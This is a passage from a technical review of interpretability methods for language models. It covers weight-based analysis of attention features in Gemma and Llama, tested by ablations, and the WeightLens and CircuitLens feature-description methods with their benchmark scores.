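The ablations are better evidence that these features affect attention. In each sampled layer of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng drew 100 query specialists. For each one, they took the Neuronpedia prompt that activates it most, cut the prompt off where the activation peaks, and set the feature to zero. They then used KL divergence to measure how much attention changed in the head they had identified from the weights.

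Only later tokens can attend to a key hub, so for hubs they kept the rest of the prompt and measured the change in those tokens' attention to the hub. They matched each specialist or hub with a feature that was active on the same token, had a decoder row of nearly the same length, and met neither criterion in any head.

| Feature removed | Median effect, by layer | Median effect of matched feature | Cases where the effect exceeded the match |
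|---|---|---|---|
| Query specialist (KL divergence) | 0.010 to 0.246 | 0.00004 to 0.0017 | 93 to 100% |
| Key hub (share of attention) | 0.0001 to 0.0029 | 0.00001 to 0.0002 | 88 to 98% |

A divergence of 0.03, fairly typical for the specialists, is about what would result if a head went from splitting its attention evenly between two tokens to splitting it 62 and 38 percent. That is a noticeable change for a single feature. The hubs' effects are much smaller, partly because they are averaged over 50 to 80 later tokens in a typical prompt. The published figures for hubs give only the size of the change, so they don't show how often attention fell, as predicted.

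The ratio between specialists and their matches was typically about 100, but this may exaggerate the role of the weights. Each specialist was tested on a prompt chosen because the specialist peaked there, while its match just happened to be active on that prompt. Liu and Deng matched the length of the decoder rows but not how active the features were. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so a specialist ten times as active as its match could have 100 times the effect even if the head responded equally to both. Matching the features on activation strength as well would resolve this.

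The analysis also covers only the next layer. A feature's contribution stays in the residual stream, so heads two or more layers later can use it too. If only those later heads use a feature, the analysis would not count it as a specialist or a hub.

Correctly classifying a feature as a "query specialist" describes only its type of role, and readers also need to know what the feature makes the head attend to. The weights provide a list of matching key features, which someone still has to describe.

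### WeightLens

*Circuit Insights* introduces WeightLens, a method that produces full feature descriptions from weights, as word lists. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a few active features. The product of an earlier feature's decoder row and a later feature's encoder column measures how strongly the earlier feature drives the later one, regardless of the text.

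1. WeightLens projects the encoder column onto the input embeddings and keeps tokens with exceptionally high scores as candidates. It can also list the tokens the feature promotes.
2. It finds earlier features with exceptionally strong connections to the feature and adds the tokens from their descriptions.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps only those that activate the feature.
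4. It merges different forms of the same word.

The second step matters for a layer 20 feature of Gemma 2 2B that is active on "all". Its own projection lists "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. But a layer 18 feature that connects to it very strongly has a projection that lists "All", "all" and "ALL". Because the method uses no explainer, the result can't be a vague theme such as completeness or totality.

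WeightLens finds validated descriptions for 58.8 percent of the features in GPT-2, 32.7 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 percent in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma and Llama, this share falls in the middle layers and partly rises again in later ones. This broadly agrees with the U-shape Liu and Deng report for Gemma, although the two methods use different kinds of features and different criteria.

*Circuit Insights* compares WeightLens with the descriptions on Neuronpedia and with MaxAct*, a method from Puri and colleagues that describes features using text that strongly activates them. The scores below are averages over ten layers of Gemma 2 2B, for features that don't depend on context. Responsiveness measures whether a feature is more active on text that fits its description than on other text. Purity measures whether it is active on little else.

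| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens with promoted tokens | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

WeightLens clearly outscores the other methods on clarity, the test that uses newly written texts. *Circuit Insights* attributes their lower scores to overgeneralisation, which a topical bias would produce for a feature that responds to one word. However, WeightLens has a built-in advantage on this test because it keeps only words that have already activated the feature on their own.

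The explainers have better purity scores, so their broader descriptions include something that the word lists omit. For example, Neuronpedia describes one layer 3 feature as Python code that uses matplotlib, a plotting library. WeightLens keeps "receptor", which activates the feature without context and appears often in the excerpts that activate it most strongly, but rejects "plots" and "plotted" because they activate it only in context. The topical description and the word list therefore each omit part of what activates the feature.

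Adding promoted tokens lowered clarity and left faithfulness unchanged. Faithfulness was close to zero for every method, so these results are not good evidence that the tokens are useless. Changing one transcoder feature rarely has much effect on the output, and *Circuit Insights* suggests intervening on groups of features instead.

### CircuitLens

Most features in Gemma and Llama have no validated word list. Explainers that read activating text also do badly on these features, so *Circuit Insights* proposes a second method, CircuitLens, which traces what causes each activation.

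CircuitLens takes 100 passages from across the feature's range of strengths. For each one, it calculates how much every earlier token contributed to the activation through each attention head:

contribution = (attention from the current token to the earlier one) × (match between what the head copies and the feature's encoder column)

The method hides all tokens except the active ones and those with exceptionally large contributions. It can also have the model continue the text, and then it marks the new tokens that the feature helped produce. Next, it groups passages with similar causes. An explainer describes each group, then combines the descriptions.

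For a layer 12 feature of Gemma 2 2B, the active tokens alone show no clear pattern. The contributing tokens, which include "the", "this", "former" and "latter", show that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned or marked as definite. This grammatical role applies to any subject, and an ordinary explainer would have to find it among all the other words in the excerpts. A layer 21 feature is active on the word "on" and certain verbs, and it mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

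The method can also confirm a topic. Another layer 21 feature is often active on "and", "our", "in" and "the", but in one group of passages it helps the model name body parts, such as "knee" after "flexion in". A description based only on the marked words would have made this feature seem more grammatical than it is.

With the same large collection of text, CircuitLens had an average clarity of 0.62 over ten layers of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.43 for MaxAct*. With a collection about a hundredth of the size, CircuitLens matched MaxAct*'s clarity of 0.43 but had lower responsiveness (0.52 against 0.70). Even with the large collection, its clarity at layer 12 was only 0.27.

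CircuitLens changes both the evidence and the instructions given to the explainer, so these gains don't show whether the explainer had lacked evidence or had a bias toward topics. The new prompt includes instructions to look first for repeated words, punctuation and grammatical patterns, and to "avoid speculative semantic labels unless literal patterns support them". Giving ordinary excerpts to an explainer with this prompt would help distinguish these causes. The tracing is also slow. Describing 1,000 features takes about 8 hours on one processor of a kind common in AI research, and following 15 new tokens per passage adds about 12 hours.

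CircuitLens treats the attention in each passage as given. It can show that "the" contributed to the layer 12 feature through a certain head, but not which features made the head attend to "the". It would therefore not fully describe the invented pronoun feature, which makes a head attend to names. Liu and Deng's query projection could complete the description by identifying the keys the feature matches, and an ablation could then test whether removing the feature reduces the head's attention to names.
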